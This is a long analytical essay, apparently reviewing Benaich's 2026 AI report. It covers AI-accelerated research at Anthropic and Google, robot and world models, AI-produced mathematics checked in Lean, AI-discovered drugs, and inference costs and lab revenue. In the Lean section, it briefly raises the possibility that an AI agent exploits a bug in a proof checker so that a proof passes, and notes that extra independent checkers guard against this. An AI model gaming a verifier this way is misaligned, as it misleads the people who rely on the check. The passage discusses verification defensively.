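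Anthropic's statements moved toward METR's estimate over the year. In April the company wrote that AI was "well short of" doubling its pace of progress. In the public version of an August report, it said AI had made research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version was less definite: Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

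The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but said that those models might already have crossed the threshold. Five days later, on 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", rather than on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this because an expected speed-up counts as much as an observed one.

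Anthropic and METR still differ over the summer's models, but the word "threshold" makes their disagreement sound larger than it is. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either side's measurements.

### Google's different answer

Google DeepMind looked for the same effect in its own work and found no significant speed-up, according to *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on that model. AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but the lab's internal index of model capabilities had kept rising at a steady rate, Decrypt (October 2026) reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

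Google also reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The other 12% is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 26%, because Google's figure covers only code changes, while Anthropic's covers all kinds of model development and includes work that a person supervised and corrected.

Both companies may be right. Their models, staff and ways of working differ, and Google may have had other bottlenecks, such as waiting for experiments to finish. Google's result also shows that AI can write most of a lab's code without visibly changing the pace of progress, as one would expect if writing code was never the main limit. But Google measured itself, and METR's outside check covered only Anthropic. Benaich's essay uses only Anthropic's figures, which are too narrow a basis for a general claim that AI is speeding up the building of AI.

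Google's own account then changed. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. He was using the term loosely to mean AI that helps to build its successors. The interview appeared on 29 November, after Google had released Gemini 4 Carbon, so he may have been describing progress that came too late for the October report. AI could also contribute a lot while the overall pace stays the same, if each further improvement takes more work than the last. An interview remark is weaker evidence than a measured trend, but Kavukcuoglu is in a good position to know.

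Such comparisons would be easier if several labs published a measure in the same form. One candidate is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text at the end of pretraining, the first stage of training. OpenAI released its models' pretraining losses in November, and *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) followed with Anthropic's on 4 December. Models learn to write code and solve science problems in the second stage, reinforcement learning. If AI were speeding up mainly that stage, neither company's figures would show it.

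## Robots and world models

Benaich thinks robotics is approaching its "GPT-2 moment" because broader pre-training is helping robots with unfamiliar tasks. In pre-training, a robot trains on many different tasks before being prepared for a particular job. His examples are S1, a robot model from the American company Skild AI, and two *world models*, GAIA-4 and Odyssey-3, which predict how a scene will change in response to actions.

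### What GPT-2 showed

Before GPT-2, developers usually trained a model to translate text or answer questions by giving it thousands of examples of that one task. In 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to predict the next word in text from about 8 million web pages, then tested it on such tasks without further training. To get a summary, the researchers gave it an article followed by "TL;DR:" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read") and let it continue. On one set of questions about short passages, GPT-2 matched or beat three of four older systems that had learned from more than 127,000 examples.

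GPT-2 was still a poor tool. Its summaries were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article, and it answered about 4% of one set of factual questions correctly. But results improved as the model got larger, and OpenAI built GPT-3 the next year. ChatGPT came almost four years after GPT-2. Benaich's comparison is therefore a modest one. It suggests robots with broad but unreliable abilities, perhaps years before most people can depend on them.

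The matching change in robotics would be a single model that can do a new job without more training. Skild AI's *Introducing S1* explains that a moderately complex task now takes tens to hundreds of hours of extra data, collected in the conditions where the robot will work. With enough of that data, a model trained from scratch can do as well as one with broad pre-training.

Unlike Benaich, Skild places most of robotics in the era of BERT, a 2018 language model that needed extra training for each use. It wants to reach the equivalent of GPT-3, which could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, and counts GPT-2 among the "research prototypes" that came before GPT-3. The Information's *Robots Are in Their GPT-2 Era* compares robots to GPT-2, as Benaich does, but stresses how bad they still are at simple tasks such as untangling cables and chopping vegetables.

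### Skild's S1

To teach S1 a job, a person does it once on camera. S1 takes the video as a prompt and turns it into movements that suit the robot's own body and the objects in front of it. The model's weights don't change. In pre-training, S1 also received its tasks only as demonstrations. These could come from a different scene, camera angle or body, so copying the movements exactly would not have worked.

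Skild AI shows S1 doing four jobs that were not in its training data: potting a plant, cooking pancakes, making pour-over coffee and assembling a kit. The jobs take up to ten minutes and involve dozens of steps. The robot started potting the plant 11 minutes after the team began recording the demonstration. In another example, the demonstration video showed a watering can but the robot had only a cup of water, so it used the cup.

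Skild's controlled study is better evidence than company videos, which naturally show good runs. Skild trained two versions of a model with the same data, the same computing power and almost the same design. One version received its task as a video demonstration and the other as a written instruction. After 100,000 hours of pre-training data, the video version scored 66% on unseen tasks and the text version scored 9%. On familiar tasks, the text version led by 53% to 43% after 1,000 hours of data, but lost that lead as the data grew.

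This supports Benaich's claim only in part. The video version got better at unseen tasks with more pre-training, as he says. But the text version failed at most steps despite having the same 100,000 hours, so breadth alone was not enough. The text version is also the closer counterpart to GPT-2 in 2019, because it got no example of the task. The video version also received more information, since a video of someone flipping a pancake shows hand movements that are hard to describe in a sentence. This isn't a problem for a factory that can film a worker, but it means the 57-point gap comes partly from better instructions.

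Extra training still helps. Skild AI estimates that the text version needs about 380 demonstrations of a new task, with a person steering the robot remotely, to match what the video version does after one video. Mossalgue reports in *Skild's S1 aims to cut robot training time with a single video* that this would take 50 to 100 hours. With 2,000 demonstrations, the text version reached 86%, well above the video version's 66%. Mossalgue describes a similar pattern at Generalist, another robotics company, whose GEN-1.5 model averaged 59% on ten short tasks after a few seconds of demonstration and 83% after a little training on five minutes of data. A single video seems to be a quick way to get a first attempt, but a customer who needs reliability would probably still collect more demonstrations.

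### Why 66% is not a completion rate

Benaich calls the measure "cumulative per-step success". The testers divide a task into steps, mark each step as done or failed, and calculate the share done. They then average these shares across tasks. When the robot fails at a step, a person corrects the failure so that the robot can try the next one. Without that help, an early failure could end the run and leave the later steps ungraded.

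Suppose a robot attempts a ten-step job 100 times and succeeds at 660 of the 1,000 steps. Its score is 66%, but the number of jobs it finishes without help depends on how the failures are spread across the attempts.

| Pattern of failures | Score | Jobs finished without help |
|---|---|---|
| 66 runs go perfectly and 34 fail at every step | 66% | 66% |
| Each step has a 66% chance of success, whatever happened before | 66% | About 1.6% (0.66¹⁰) |
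| Every run fails at three or four steps | 66% | 0% |

S1's true completion rate could be anywhere from zero to 66%. It is probably well below 66% on the longest jobs, since any of their dozens of steps can go wrong. If failures were independent, a robot would need to succeed at about 99% of steps to finish a ten-step job nine times out of ten. Benaich names the measure in his essay without explaining it, so a reader could easily think S1 finishes two jobs in three.

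### GAIA-4: recorded drives that react

Robots can also learn or practice inside a world model. Wayve, a British self-driving company, uses its GAIA models to simulate roads.

A recording of a drive is a poor test for an AI driver, the program that controls the car. If the program steers left where the original driver went straight, the recording still shows the car going straight. Testers can see that the two disagreed but not what would have happened next. To find out, they need a closed-loop simulation, which *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) defines as one where the driver's actions change the simulation and therefore the next images the driver receives.

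Benaich describes GAIA-4 as a way to make such simulations from real drives. The loop works roughly like this:

1. The simulation starts from a scene that a real car recorded, and the AI driver receives the camera images.
2. The AI driver decides how to steer and brake.
3. GAIA-4 generates the images that the cameras would capture from the car's new position.
4. The AI driver receives those images and decides again.

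The previous version, GAIA-3, could already replay a real drive with the car on a different path, according to *Video Generation Models as World Models* (2026), a survey of the field. The advance in GAIA-4 seems to be that the AI driver chooses the path as it drives.

Other road users don't react to the AI driver, because they follow their recorded paths. Suppose a van was close behind the car in the original drive, and in the simulation the AI driver brakes hard for a ball in the road. A real van driver would brake too, but the simulated van keeps going and hits the car, so the AI driver is blamed for a crash that might never have happened. The simulation also can't show whether other drivers would let the car into a queue. It is more useful where reactions matter less, such as on a road with parked cars or construction work. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, has a simulator that can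 also change how other road users behave (Waymo, 2026).

Errors can also build up. *HelloWorld* (2026), a paper on a similar simulator, explains that once the car leaves the recorded route, the AI driver relies on generated images and the world model relies on its own earlier output. If the model draws a curb slightly in the wrong place, the mistake may carry over into the following images. Wayve would need to compare simulated drives with real ones to find out how much this matters, but Benaich's essay reports no such comparison.

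### Odyssey-3: from video to robot arms

OpenAI could collect GPT-2's training text from the web, but there is no similar supply of recordings from robots. World models partly avoid this shortage because they can learn from ordinary video. According to Odyssey, its Odyssey-2 Pro model, the predecessor to Odyssey-3, predicts a new frame of video every 50 milliseconds. It bases each prediction on the current state of the scene, the latest action and a history of both.

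Odyssey-3 uses this kind of visual pre-training to learn controls for robots, cars and games. In the robot experiments, the model had already learned from video how scenes look and change. The company then trained it on tens of hours of robot-arm demonstrations so that it could connect the arm's movements with their effects. When the arms later missed a grasp, they recovered, although none of the demonstrations had shown how.

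The video training may explain the recoveries. After a missed grasp, the object has often moved, and a model that only imitates its demonstrations may have no example to follow. NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs* argues that a robot model built on a video world model needs fewer demonstrations because it has already learned something about how objects move. NVIDIA offers such a world model, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

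Skild says robots usually need tens to hundreds of hours of demonstrations, so tens of hours is not clearly a small amount. The recoveries are more interesting, but Benaich gives no success rate or number of trials for them, and Skild reports that S1 also tries again after mistakes it was never trained to fix. Benaich calls the results early and says only that physical AI "may need fewer demonstrations", which is a fair reading.

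The results for GAIA-4 and Odyssey-3 come from the companies that developed them, and Air Street holds shares in both companies. It backed Odyssey's first funding round in 2024, and other investors valued the company at $1.45 billion in June 2026 (Air Street Press, *From driving the world to dreaming it*). Odyssey competes with the much larger Google DeepMind, which announced its own real-time world model on 27 October (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, *Genie 4*, 2026).

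### Robots already at work

According to PyTorchKR, the main figure on the report's robotics web page is Waymo's 220 million driverless miles. Waymo had already announced nearly 200 million in February, so the figure was probably some months old by October. The mileage is much stronger evidence of reliability than any of the laboratory results, because nobody was behind the wheel to correct mistakes. But Waymo's cars do one job in selected cities, so their mileage is weak evidence of whether a robot can learn a new task from a video.

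Wayve is at an earlier stage of deployment. In September it began offering rides in London through Uber, which Wayve (2026) calls the first autonomous ride-hailing service in the UK. *Uber just launched the UK's first autonomous rides in London* (Lewis, 2026) reports that the rides are supervised, with a driver on board.

Skild AI says S1 is already in use with commercial partners but gives no figures on how well it performs for them, so the case for a "GPT-2 moment" still rests mainly on companies' own experiments. But Benaich has been too pessimistic about robots before. In 2024 he wrongly forecast that investment in humanoids would trail off.

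## Mathematics and drug discovery

Benaich's evidence that AI is contributing to science comes mainly from mathematics and medicine. His count of solved mathematical problems was out of date by the day he published it, and the drugs he lists in clinical trials are still years from a clear result.

### Nine open problems

Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of unsolved problems. By Benaich's count, AI had solved four of them autonomously, and people and AI had solved another five together.

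Working mathematicians propose the problems and, according to the mathematics site 3Blue1Brown, supply each problem's history, its exact wording for the AI, and a *verifier*, a program that checks proposed solutions. Three mathematicians on an editorial board then judge whether the problem matters enough. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, a problem at the lowest of four levels must be at least ten years old, and two independent teams must have worked on it. A solution at the highest level would be a candidate for one of the year's best results in all of mathematics.

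Epoch includes only problems whose answers the verifier can check. A Hadamard matrix, for example, is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half of their positions. Until this summer, nobody had found one with 668 rows. There are far too many possible grids to search through, but a computer can check a proposed one in a moment by comparing its 222,778 pairs of rows. Epoch leaves out problems that need a general argument because they can't be checked this way.

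Epoch usually runs the leading labs' new models four times on each problem. When the verifier accepts an answer, Epoch notes it on the problem's page, but it raises the headline total and retires the problem only after a mathematician has confirmed the solution.

Deciding who deserves the credit is harder. Until September, Epoch AI credited AI with a solution only if AI had found it autonomously. In August it credited people with solving a problem about a symmetry group called M23, because one of the solvers said nobody could draw a sharp line between the human and the AI reasoning. On 16 September, three weeks before Benaich published, Epoch introduced the label "human + AI" on its *FrontierMath* page for solutions in which AI was instrumental but not autonomous. Under the old rule, most of Benaich's five joint solutions would have counted as human.

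The nine is not a success rate, because Epoch has added and removed problems over time and estimates that between 10% and 40% of them have no solution that a verifier could accept.

### How quickly the count dated

On 6 October, two days before Benaich published, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results from an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 722 papers on 372 open problems. OpenAI reported that the model attempted about 4,000 problems, and that it fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. The average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. OpenAI has since withdrawn three of the papers because of a sign error.

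Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, which a verifier can often check. Epoch's count could not have included most of the others, even if its page had been up to date.

In August, *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked at five well-known lists of open problems and found three problems that people had solved with AI during the year. That number was also out of date by the end of November.

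One of the new results is a computer-checked AI proof in physics, which OpenAI released on 26 October. It shows that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Dan Kagan-Kans reported in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that a committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. In its own account, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross et al., November 2026), the committee criticizes OpenAI for not properly crediting the earlier human work behind the proof. The proof settles half of a Millennium Prize problem. The other half, proving that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero (the "mass gap"), was still open in late November.

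The matrix multiplication result concerns how fast the number of steps grows as matrices get larger. The schoolbook method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ steps. By 2024 researchers had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.371, and many expected the true value to be 2. In October, OpenAI reached an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, for matrices of complex numbers. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) soon gave an independent proof that constructs the method explicitly. Other researchers extended the bound to every number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide.

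On 24 November OpenAI proved that no method of multiplying matrices can have an exponent below 9/4. The theorist Bill Gasarch had thought in October that 2.25 might be the final value, but he writes in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that "it never occurred to me" that anyone would prove it. For matrices with n = 10,000 rows, n³ is a trillion and n^2.25 is a billion. Software will not get a thousand times faster, though, because the exponent leaves out a constant factor that can be enormous. Maier (2026) expects no change in practical computing in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

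Two more results from the same day concern linear programming, the search for the best plan within fixed limits, such as the cheapest delivery routes for a fleet of trucks. The limits define a many-sided shape, usually in many dimensions, and a best plan lies at one of its corners. A standard approach, the simplex method, moves from corner to corner along the edges. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture held that a reasonably short path always exists between any two corners. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, defines this to mean that the number of edges needed is at most some polynomial in the number of sides and dimensions. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that OpenAI's model disproved the conjecture in a 57-page paper. On some shapes, therefore, the simplex method can need a very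 large number of steps even if it always picks the best edge.

The other result is a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, meaning that the number of arithmetic steps grows only polynomially with the number of variables and constraints, however many digits the numbers have. Earlier polynomial-time algorithms could need more steps when the numbers were longer. Because of the Hirsch result, the new algorithm can't simply start at any corner and follow the edges. Kalai, who has studied such questions for years, writes in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (2026) that major AI-driven results now exist in all areas of mathematics.

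The Riemann hypothesis is the most famous of the five. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann linked the distribution of the prime numbers to the points where the zeta function equals zero. He hypothesized that all of these zeros, apart from a set mathematicians already understand, have a real part of exactly 1/2. One of OpenAI's October papers proved that none has a real part above 7/8, which was already a major advance. This bound limits the error in the predicted number of primes below x to roughly x^(7/8). The full hypothesis lowers that to roughly x^(1/2), so for primes below 10¹⁶ the possible error falls from about 10¹⁴ to about 10⁸.

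Six weeks after the 7/8 result, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that he had worked on it with Claude for months, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. Epoch would probably label the proof "human + AI". The single-prompt results are closer to autonomous work. Given those results, Benaich's grade of "partial" for last year's forecast that agents would make an end-to-end scientific discovery looks strict, at least in mathematics.

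### What Lean adds

Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and no readable paper accompanies it. Lean accepts a step only if it follows from definitions, assumptions and earlier results. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic.

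People still have some checking to do, especially when AI wrote the code. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London lists four questions on the blog Xena, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

1. Does the statement in Lean mean the same as the theorem in ordinary language?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove exactly that statement?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean?

Even a careful reader can miss the first. By Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

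For the Riemann hypothesis, volunteers answered all four questions in a day. The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, where experts had vetted it. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code and two independent tools confirmed that it proves Mathlib's statement. Several separately written checkers then accepted the proof. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that the extra checkers matter because AI models have become very good at finding bugs in this kind of software. Breitner wrote one of the checkers, which comes with a mathematical proof that it cannot accept a false proof. He has not yet seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

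Few of the October papers have gone through all of this. Buzzard counts about 290 with Lean code, and in about 38 of those the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did. A paper can also have a correct Lean proof and a faulty written one. Torres reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof for OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not correspond to the written proof. Anyone who wants to build on the written argument still has to check it.

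Prose proofs take much longer to check. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. A specialist had already been reading it for months. Within about eight hours of the posting, people using AI models had reported problems in it.

Checking a proof in Lean doesn't show why the theorem is true. Alpöge said that written versions of his proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that distilling the ideas will take years.

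### Three drugs in trials

A new medicine usually goes through three phases of trials. Phase 1 tests it on a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to find out which doses are safe and how long the drug stays in the body. It provides little evidence about whether the drug works. Phase 2 tests the drug on patients, usually up to a few hundred. An early Phase 2a trial checks for signs of benefit, and a larger Phase 2b trial helps researchers choose the dose. In Phase 3, hundreds or thousands of patients receive either the drug or a comparison, such as a placebo, and regulators rely mainly on these results to decide whether to approve the drug.

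Benaich names three drugs. AI contributed something different to each, going by the companies' descriptions.

| Drug | Disease | Stage in October 2026 | What AI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB-0895 (Generate:Biomedicines) | Severe asthma | Phase 3, recruiting | Improved an antibody against a known target |
| Rentosertib (Insilico) | Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis | Phase 3, recruiting | Picked the target and designed the molecule |
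| ENV-294 (Enveda) | Eczema and asthma | Entering Phase 2b | Helped to identify promising molecules in plants |

Rentosertib is the best test of AI drug discovery because AI had the largest role in creating it. The drug is designed to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a progressive scarring of the lungs with no known cause. Insilico's software identified the protein TNIK as a target, and other AI models proposed molecules to block it. Chemists and biologists then made and tested the molecules.

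The published results come from a Phase 2a trial of 71 patients in China, which Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) describe in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*. The trial mainly tested safety over 12 weeks, and side effects were about as common with the drug as with the placebo. It also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a full breath. On average, this amount rose by 98 milliliters in the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by 20 milliliters in the 17 on the placebo.

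That is promising, since patients with this disease normally lose lung capacity. But the groups were tiny, and the published margins of error imply a 95% range of roughly −10 to 250 milliliters for the difference of about 119 milliliters, so it could still be due to chance. Insilico registered the Phase 3 trial around the middle of 2026, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs, so the trial was only months old when Benaich wrote.

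GB-0895 is more likely to succeed, but it is a weaker test of AI. It blocks TSLP, a protein that helps trigger inflammation in the airways. Tezepelumab, an approved asthma drug, already blocks the same protein with an injection every four weeks. Generate used AI to make an antibody that binds more tightly and lasts longer, and it hopes patients will need an injection only every six months. Because the target was already proven, the company could go straight from Phase 1 to Phase 3, where it plans to treat about 1,600 patients for a year. If the trials succeed, they will show that AI can improve a known type of drug, but not that it can find a new way to treat asthma.

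Enveda looks for drugs among the chemicals in plants. Its AI models use measurements of plant extracts to predict the structures of the molecules in them, which helps scientists decide which ones to isolate and test. Enveda found ENV-294, a pill, this way. It is the furthest of the three drugs from approval, and each of its two planned uses will need separate evidence.

Reaching Phase 3 is an achievement, but many drugs fail there. BIO, an American industry group, reported in *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors* that 58% of the programs in Phase 3 between 2011 and 2020 went on to an application for approval. Raminderpal Singh, writing in Drug Target Review, thinks Phase 3 results will determine whether AI can transform drug development.

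### Selling data and models

Benaich is also enthusiastic about companies that earn money from drug discovery without owning drugs. A traditional biotech company spends years developing a medicine and loses most of its investment if the trials fail. A company that licenses data or models gets paid while its customers take that risk.

Tempus, for example, collects records and genetic data from cancer patients. It licenses data to the drug maker AstraZeneca and to Pathos, a smaller company that uses AI to develop cancer drugs. The three are building a large AI model together. When they announced the deal in 2025, Tempus put its fees at $200 million. Tempus's chief executive, Eric Lefkofsky, co-founded Pathos, so Pathos is not a fully independent customer.

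Noetik instead licenses its "virtual-cell" models, which predict how cells behave. The drug maker GSK pays annual fees under a five-year agreement to use them in cancer research.

These deals suit investors because the seller earns income long before any drug is ready. In return, the seller usually gives up most of the profit from a successful medicine. The fees show that drug companies think the data and models are worth trying, but the companies could keep paying for years before anyone knows whether better medicines result.

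### Why medicines take longer

OpenAI's model produced results on about 9% of the problems it attempted. Drugs succeed about as often. BIO estimates that roughly 8% of the programs that entered Phase 1 between 2011 and 2020 would win approval. But OpenAI could tolerate thousands of failed proof attempts because each used only some computing time. A failed drug can take years and many millions of dollars, and it exposes patients to a treatment that doesn't help them.

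AI has mostly sped up the work before clinical trials. Insilico took about 18 months to go from choosing TNIK as its target to selecting rentosertib as its drug candidate in early 2021. More than five years later, the drug is still in trials. Even if AI had done that early work overnight, patients would still have to take the drug long enough for researchers to see whether their lungs get worse more slowly. Stanford HAI says that in drug discovery generally, AI can propose molecules far faster than anyone can test them.

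Better predictions, like those Benaich praises at his portfolio company Profluent, could keep some bad drug candidates out of trials. But a molecule that performs well in the laboratory may not help patients. Timmerman Report compares much of the current work to searching for lost keys under a streetlight, because researchers build models where they have plenty of data, even though it is often unclear how those measurements relate to patients' health. In mathematics, by contrast, the goal is to satisfy the verifier or prove the Lean statement, so a model that learns to do this has solved the problem.

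## Cheaper inference, rising revenue and the data centers behind them

Running a model costs far less than it used to, which is partly why OpenAI could set one to work on thousands of open problems. Benaich argues that cheaper inference makes more work worth giving to agents, so the labs earn more and companies build data centers to meet the demand. The evidence for falling prices and rising revenue is good. The link between demand and construction is less certain, because the builders are spending several times what the leading labs earn.

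### What became 47% cheaper

Benaich reports that reaching a fixed benchmark score has become 47% cheaper each quarter since 2023. The figure comes from *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, Epoch AI, 2026), which tracked five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess.

The method starts with a score, such as 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning. Roodman estimates the average cost per question for each model that reaches the score, takes the lowest as the price for that date, and tracks how it changes as new models come out. Models that never reach the score are left out, however cheap they are. METR (2026) points out that all such measures have this limit.

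In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% for about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 per question, about 1/750 of the price, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026).

That is an unusually steep case. On average, the price falls by 47% at a time, so four falls in a row leave 0.53⁴, or about 8%, of the original price. Work that cost a dollar a year ago now costs about 8 cents, roughly a 13-fold drop. The rate of decline varies with the kind of test and with how long models have been able to reach the score.

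| What Epoch AI measured | Fall per quarter | Times cheaper after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five benchmarks | 47% | 13 |
| Mathematics | 50–52% | 16–19 |
| Games and puzzles | 39–43% | 7–10 |
| A score that models have only just reached | 66% | 75 |
| The same score two years later | 32% | 4.7 |

Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can charge extra for a new ability until competitors offer it too. Someone planning to use a two-year-old level of ability should therefore expect its price to fall by a factor of about 5 in the next year, not 13.

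Better chips explain only a small part of the fall. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. That would cut the price of inference by a factor of about 1.5 per year, leaving a factor of almost 9 to other causes. Epoch AI points to more efficient software, shorter reasoning and distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a large one.

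Other estimates differ, but they all show a fast decline. *The Price of Progress* (2025), in its comparison of frontier models, puts it at 5 to 10 times per year. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, which uses Artificial Analysis's cost per task, gets about 30 times. List prices have fallen more slowly. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) found that the median price of a million tokens dropped from about $30 in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026, or roughly fourfold per year. The median includes expensive new models, whereas Roodman always uses the cheapest one that can do the job.

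Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, objected that AI companies lose money, so investors may be paying for part of the decline in prices. They probably are, but subsidies can't explain much of it. Charging half of what inference costs lowers the price by a factor of 2, while a 13-fold decline each year lowers it by a factor of about 2,000 in three years. For subsidies to produce that decline, labs would have to charge a far smaller share of their costs every year.

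A second reader objected that the price of an answer differs from the price of finished work. I think this is the more serious objection for a business.

The total also includes failed attempts, the software around the model and the person who checks the result. If a task costs $10 in inference and $40 in checking, making inference 13 times cheaper lowers the total from $50 to about $41, or only 18%. Checking still matters because none of the models Epoch AI tried on its own office tasks in November met Epoch's standard for employees.

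### Why agents use so much inference

A model keeps no memory between calls, so each time an agent takes a step, the harness sends the model the task again with some record of what has happened so far. Suppose an agent repairs a program in 50 steps, and each step adds 1,000 tokens of code or error messages to that record. The model processes 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second and 50,000 at the last, or about 1.3 million in total. A person who asks one question with 1,000 tokens of background uses less than a thousandth of that. Some harnesses reduce the total by summarizing older steps, and many providers charge less for text the model has recently processed, but the agent still uses far more than the single question does.

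Newer models also tend to reason at greater length, which is why *The Price of Progress* found that the total cost of running a benchmark had stayed flat or risen, even as the price of reaching a given score fell.

Cheaper inference can therefore lead to more spending on inference. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in the nineteenth century that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. But after a 13-fold fall in price, spending rises only if people buy more than 13 times as much.

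So far they seem to be buying enough. Activant Capital's *Inference is Accelerating* (2026) reports that inference takes up about two thirds of all AI computing, up from one third in 2023, and that Amazon's cloud business handled more tokens in the first quarter of 2026 than in its whole history before that. Activant is an investment firm, so its claims deserve some caution, but Epoch AI's figures also show growing use. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the share of people using AI nearly every day has more than doubled. At OpenAI, researchers' use of coding agents has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That figure values their use at list prices, which OpenAI's staff don't pay, so it is weak evidence of what customers would spend.

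Benaich jokes that AI companies either die trying to reach the frontier or live long enough to serve inference. Together AI and Fireworks, which sell inference by running models for other companies, have each passed $1 billion in annual recurring revenue, Activant reports.

### From $30 billion to $105 billion

OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue run rate rose from about $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by late summer. A run rate is recent revenue, often a single month's, scaled up to a year. At $105 billion, the two companies were together taking in about $8.75 billion a month.

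When companies grow this fast, their run rate is much higher than the revenue they have earned. If the combined run rate grew steadily from January to the end of August, it rose by about 17% a month, and the companies earned roughly $40 billion over those eight months. They will earn $105 billion in a year only if customers keep spending at the late-summer rate for twelve months. Customers may well spend more, but a month with unusually heavy use or a few large contracts can also make the run rate too high an estimate of annual revenue.

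Anthropic accounts for much of the growth. According to Activant, its revenue run rate rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter, matching the combined run rate of Anthropic and OpenAI at the start of the year. The six leading Chinese AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

Customers could get about 19 times as much work per month after eight months, assuming that all of the revenue pays for inference, that customers want the same level of ability throughout, and that the labs' prices follow Epoch AI's trend. Over that period, spending rises 3.5-fold and prices would fall to about 18% of their starting level, which gives 3.5/0.18, or about 19. If prices fell only fivefold per year, the low end of the range in *The Price of Progress*, customers would get about 10 times as much.

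The true increase is probably smaller, because the assumptions are generous. The revenue includes subscriptions that people barely use, and many customers switch to a better model as soon as one appears instead of paying less for the same capability. Claude Fable 5.2, which leads the Intelligence Index, costs more than $26 per task. Much of the new revenue therefore comes from customers paying for harder work as well as more work.

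The labs' costs are rising too. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that this spending grows about fourfold per year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Until late summer, their combined revenue was growing faster, at a pace of more than sixfold per year. If that pace continued into the autumn, computing was taking a shrinking share of their revenue.

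### Building ahead of the revenue

Four US hyperscalers, the companies with the largest cloud data centers, have told investors they expect combined capital expenditure of about $733 billion in 2026. That total covers everything they build or buy for long-term use, including warehouses and equipment unrelated to AI.

Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion to build, so $733 billion would pay for about 19 gigawatts if all of it went to such centers. Stanford HAI estimates that all the world's AI data centers had a combined capacity of 29.6 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Because a gigawatt-scale center takes about two years to build, much of this year's spending is a bet on demand in 2027 and 2028.

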